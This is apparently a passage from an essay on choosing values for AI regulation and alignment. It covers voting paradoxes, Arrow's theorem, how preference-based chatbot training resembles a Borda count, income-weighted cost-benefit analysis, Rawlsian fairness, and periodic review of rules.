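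Animals depend on people to speak for them. The hens in van de Poel's example got their 450 square centimetres because people cared about hens. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock, learn their values only from people, and might treat the animals even worse than farmhands do. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that animals and small children may need dedicated representatives. Someone would still have to choose those representatives. Extending standing can also go wrong. Baum points out that if AI systems ever deserved a vote, people could make enough copies of them to outvote everyone else.

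### What people say and what they do

Baum illustrates the measurement problem with an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked how she thinks she should drive would save energy. A designer could defend either car as following her real values.

The method used to measure people's values can greatly affect the results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the present against the future, some based on surveys and some on behaviour. The implied discount rates ran from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. Some of the variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates.

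One response is to ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Taiwan's assembly was a modest attempt at this. But careful thought can lead to conclusions most people would hate. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after much reflection that it is wrong to have children.

### Why no voting rule is neutral

Even with perfect information about what everyone wants, a regulator still has to combine it. Imagine three legislators choosing a rule for hiring software.

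| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Audit | Appeal |
| Ben | Audit | Appeal | Ban |
| Chloe | Appeal | Ban | Audit |

Three legislators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are choosing between a ban, an audit and a right of appeal. Ana and Chloe prefer a ban to an audit, Ana and Ben prefer an audit to a right of appeal, and Ben and Chloe prefer a right of appeal to a ban. Each legislator's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore get the result she wants by putting that option last.

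The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose we want a method that combines people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It should work whatever rankings people have, and the group ranking should cover every option and never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B, not on where they rank other options. Arrow showed that the only method meeting all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always win.

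Conitzer and colleagues explain that voting methods used in practice usually give up the last condition. In their example, three methods pick three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, which forms a circle. Ranked pairs breaks it by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

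If someone removes A, which came last in the Borda count, B now beats C by 13 to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about B or C. A regulator can therefore change the result by leaving an option off a consultation form, even if that option had no chance of winning.

Public choices can still be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem, and regulators still have reason to consider them. Many sets of preferences contain no circle, for example when everyone ranks possible speed limits by how close they are to a favourite. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to methods that use reliable information about how strongly people feel. A regulator should choose the method and the list of options before it sees the votes, publish both, and check whether another reasonable method would give a different winner. If it would, the public hasn't clearly chosen anything, and the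 regulator should itself take responsibility for the decision.

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback often combine people's views without choosing a voting rule. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a scoring model on the replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. This method favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores. Some developers first reduce each comparison to its majority winner, which in effect ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, the 23 voters would produce a three-way tie. Either rule may be defensible, but few people giving feedback could know which one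 the company was using.

### Elected majorities and the rights that limit them

In a democracy, an elected legislature is the obvious body to answer all three questions. Every adult citizen has one vote, and voters who dislike a rule can remove the legislators who passed it, which they can't do to a standards committee or an AI company.

But a majority can also vote to put the burdens on someone else. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) describes a decision about where to build several polluting power plants. If residents simply vote, everyone outside one neighbourhood will want all the plants there. In an ordinary legislature, the losers can bargain, perhaps by trading their support on schools for less pollution, and they may be in the majority next time. That helps people who sometimes win, but it does little for groups that are nearly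 always outnumbered, such as recent immigrants or people on benefits.

Constitutional rights protect such groups by putting some choices beyond a majority's reach. Germany's ban on weighting lives by age, for example, doesn't depend on what a survey finds. But people can interpret rights in conflicting ways. Both sides of the dispute over Colorado's law could appeal to equality, and unelected judges would have had to decide between them. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises another objection. A rights claim usually starts from one person's case, which doesn't reveal a system's pattern of mistakes. Colorado's right of appeal has the same problem. The essay recommends treating each system as a policy and asking how it distributes resources and respect.

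Neither criticism is a sufficient reason to reject rights if they only rule out some options, such as choosing a crash victim by age, and leave elected politicians to choose among the rest.

### Values almost everyone shares

The policy scholar Barry Bozeman starts instead from "public values", which nearly everyone in a political community endorses, even if they disagree about how to achieve them. As John P. Nelson reports in Issues in Science and Technology, Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found over 90% support for freedom of speech and religion, physical liberty, equal access to civil rights, gender equality and physical safety. More than 80% supported privacy, access to health care, economic opportunity and the protection of minority interests.

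Nelson favors using these values because they change slowly, while opinions about a new technology can shift as soon as people learn more. They also come from a country's laws and political struggles, so they aren't just a list that experts drew up.

As with fairness, people can support every item on the list and still disagree about almost any rule. Someone who values both privacy and gender equality has to decide whether an employer should collect data on applicants' sex in order to check for bias. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what the values mean in particular cases, and wants more public deliberation to resolve this. Meanwhile, an agency can use the list to check for omissions, though not to decide how much privacy to give up. If it had studied a system's effect on prices but not on privacy, it would have missed something that most citizens care about.

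### The people a rule affects, and the experts

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that votes on the power plants could count in proportion to how badly the decision would affect each person. Suppose a city has ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 people. Spreading the plants out would give everyone one extra day of illness a year, while putting them all in one neighbourhood would give each resident there 12 days and everyone else none. A simple vote goes 9,000 to 1,000 for the single site. If votes count by the number of days at stake, each resident of the chosen neighbourhood has 11 votes and everyone else has one, so spreading the plants out wins by 11,000 to 9,000.

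The neighbourhood would have lost, however, if its residents had faced eight days of illness instead of 12, because their votes would have totalled only 7,000. Weighting by effect gives the worst-off more influence, but it doesn't guarantee them protection. A rule also affects companies. Meta had far more money at stake in Taiwan's law than any single user did. A regulator could count illness and ignore lost profits, which may well be right, but the regulator would then be choosing whose interests matter, which "affected people first" was supposed to settle.

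A humbler version of the question is whether the people a rule affects helped to write it, and what they can do when it harms them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares the groups that a policy document names with the people who sat on its drafting body, and calls the difference the "standing gap". The study covers 49 documents from 19 American states, concentrating on North Carolina. That state's framework for its own AI tells agencies to notify people whom a system may affect, but also says it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never gets the notice can't use the framework to demand one.

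Experts are the most likely to know what a rule will do. The lung committee needed simulations to learn how many deaths each set of weights might cause. But knowing the consequences doesn't give anyone the authority to choose between them. The same objection applies to letting Europe's standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. Industry may also find a small group of specialists easier to influence than a legislature.

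Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, think this danger would be especially serious for a single AI regulator, because it would deal with a few very rich companies that want similar things. They would rather add technical staff to the agencies that already oversee fields such as employment and medicine. Those experts would work under laws passed by elected politicians and would know enough about hiring or hospitals to notice when a new tool was undermining those laws. This is the most convincing role for experts, although it works only if the legislature has said something definite about the value.

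### What people would pay

Votes record what people prefer but not how much they care. Cost-benefit analysis tries to measure this in money, by adding up what people would pay for a rule's benefits and comparing the total with its costs. In 1981 President Reagan told American agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs, according to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026). Since 1993 an order by President Clinton has required them to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, according to Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher. The method forces an agency to state how much it would spend to prevent one death, which officials would often prefer not to do.

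Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A rich household may offer $500 for cleaner air and a poor one $50, even if the poor household suffers more from the smoke. McKenney's *Updating Circular A-4* describes the usual remedy, which is to give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person.

OMB's 2023 guidance included a formula for weighting costs and benefits by income. An agency could divide a group's median income by the national median and raise the result to the power of −1.4. A group on half the national median gets a weight of 2.64, and a group on twice the median gets 0.38. Without weights, a rule that costs 1,000 households in the richer group $100 each and is worth $60 each to 1,000 households in the poorer group loses $40,000. With the weights, its benefits count as about $158,000 and its costs as $38,000, so it passes. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final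 Circular A-4* records that OMB proposed income weighting in an April 2023 draft and kept it in the final text after public comment.

*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that applying the weights to property losses could be very inefficient. An agency planning flood defences, for example, might save a poorer family's $100,000 house before a richer family's $500,000 house. The article also warns that applying the weights to risks of death could protect people unequally. Economists often add that taxes and benefits are a cheaper way to help the poor. That is true if the government uses them, but an agency deciding where the smoke goes can't raise anyone's benefits. Leaving the weights out isn't neutral, because it gives richer people more influence.

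The formula lasted less than 15 months. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 guidance and bring back the 2003 version (White House (2025)). The administration has since moved away from cost-benefit analysis itself. Fraas and colleagues report that it has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of the costs and benefits of doing so.

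### Principles that opponents could accept

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up Baum's point that adding up people's views can't settle whose views to include or how to combine them. Gabriel draws an alternative from the political philosopher John Rawls, which is to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. In Rawls's best-known device, the veil of ignorance, people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, so a lender would have to consider that she might be the applicant.

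Choosing rules behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing who you will be in society, removes an obvious kind of bias, but people could still disagree. Suppose one system wrongly refuses loans to 4% of the majority and 8% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, or 4.4% overall. Another wrongly refuses 6% of everyone. Rawls thought people would guard against ending up in the worst position, which favours the second system. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best expected outcome, and so prefer the first.

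The veil of ignorance is more useful for testing arguments than for producing numbers. A lender could not defend the first system by arguing that it is cheaper for her. She could argue that fewer people overall lose a loan, but she would then have to explain to the minority why they should carry more of the risk.

### Three doubts

All these positions assume that values can be weighed against one another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that some of our deepest values conflict and have no common measure, so that choosing one means a real loss of the other. Psychologists similarly find that people hold what Baum calls "protected" values, which they refuse to trade no matter what they would get in return. If one person would never allow heavy pollution and another would never restrict driving, a formula would have to give infinite weight to two opposing values. Capping the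 weights makes the calculation possible but misrepresents what both people value.

Berlin's view that values have no common measure is hard to refute, but regulators still have to make decisions. His view gives them a reason to be suspicious of a single score, and to state what a decision sacrifices instead of reporting only that the benefits were larger.

Another worry is that AI systems may shape the preferences regulators consult. If a social media feed influences what people want from social media, asking them how to regulate it looks circular. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could deliberately shift a society's values to bias the AI systems that learn from them. The Knight Institute essay takes the circularity seriously but denies that it defeats democratic control. It argues that governments, markets and neighbours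 have always shaped what people want, so preferences were never free of outside influence. It also distinguishes influence from control, since someone with a misleading feed can still look for other news. This is persuasive as long as those other sources exist, so it is weaker for China's chatbots than for an American news feed.

Finally, people may be sincere and well informed but still wrong. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment to grow up properly, and that 67 countries still criminalise gay sex. They would therefore train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local majority prefers. They argue that these limits, unlike attitudes to gender roles, depend on something other than opinion; for example, the accuracy of a forecast depends on what happens.

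Kazeev and Phan admit that choosing these benchmarks is itself part of a tradition. Their list also has a gap, because by lawfulness they mainly mean that officials apply rules predictably, and a state can predictably enforce a cruel law. The limits don't settle most of what a regulator has to decide. Kazeev and Phan class disputes such as growth against conservation as legitimate trade-offs on which societies may differ. The choice of how many wrongly refused loans to tolerate for cheaper credit looks like another such trade-off.

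### Keeping the choice open to change

Since all of these answers are open to dispute, a rule should at least make it easy to see which values someone chose and to change them. Mulligan and Bamberger use the term "governance-by-design" for deliberately building values or policies into technology. They worry that once a value is in the code, the public stops noticing that anyone chose it. They want designers to keep such choices visible and, where possible, adjustable, and they want agencies to involve the public throughout a system's life. One of their examples is the US Census Bureau, which was planning to protect people's privacy by slightly altering its published statistics. It released sample data from different versions of the method so that people who relied on the statistics could see what they would lose under each.

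Making a choice visible reduces legal certainty only a little, but making it easy to revise can reduce it a lot. A bank can't plan if the measure of fairness may change every year, and an applicant can't easily learn her rights if they keep changing. People are also less likely to invest in following a rule if they expect the next government to cancel it, as happened with the income weights. But regulations can stay in force long after the facts have changed. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), a concept paper from Georgetown University, argues that existing ways of making regulations can't keep up with the digital economy. Hofweber and colleagues propose having software flag a rule for review whenever the facts or values behind it change.

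Fixed review dates seem better than reviews that could be triggered at any moment, which would leave firms unsure when the rules might change. A city could set a maximum gap in hiring rates for five years, publish the results in the fourth, invite comments and then keep or change the limit. Employers would know the rule for the whole period, and critics would know when they could next challenge it.

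Not every value should be reviewed on the same schedule, though. The weight on distance in the lung score, for example, rests on evidence about travel and delays, and that evidence will change. Germany's ban on weighting lives by age protects people partly because it is hard to alter, and elderly pedestrians would be less safe if legislators reconsidered it every five years.
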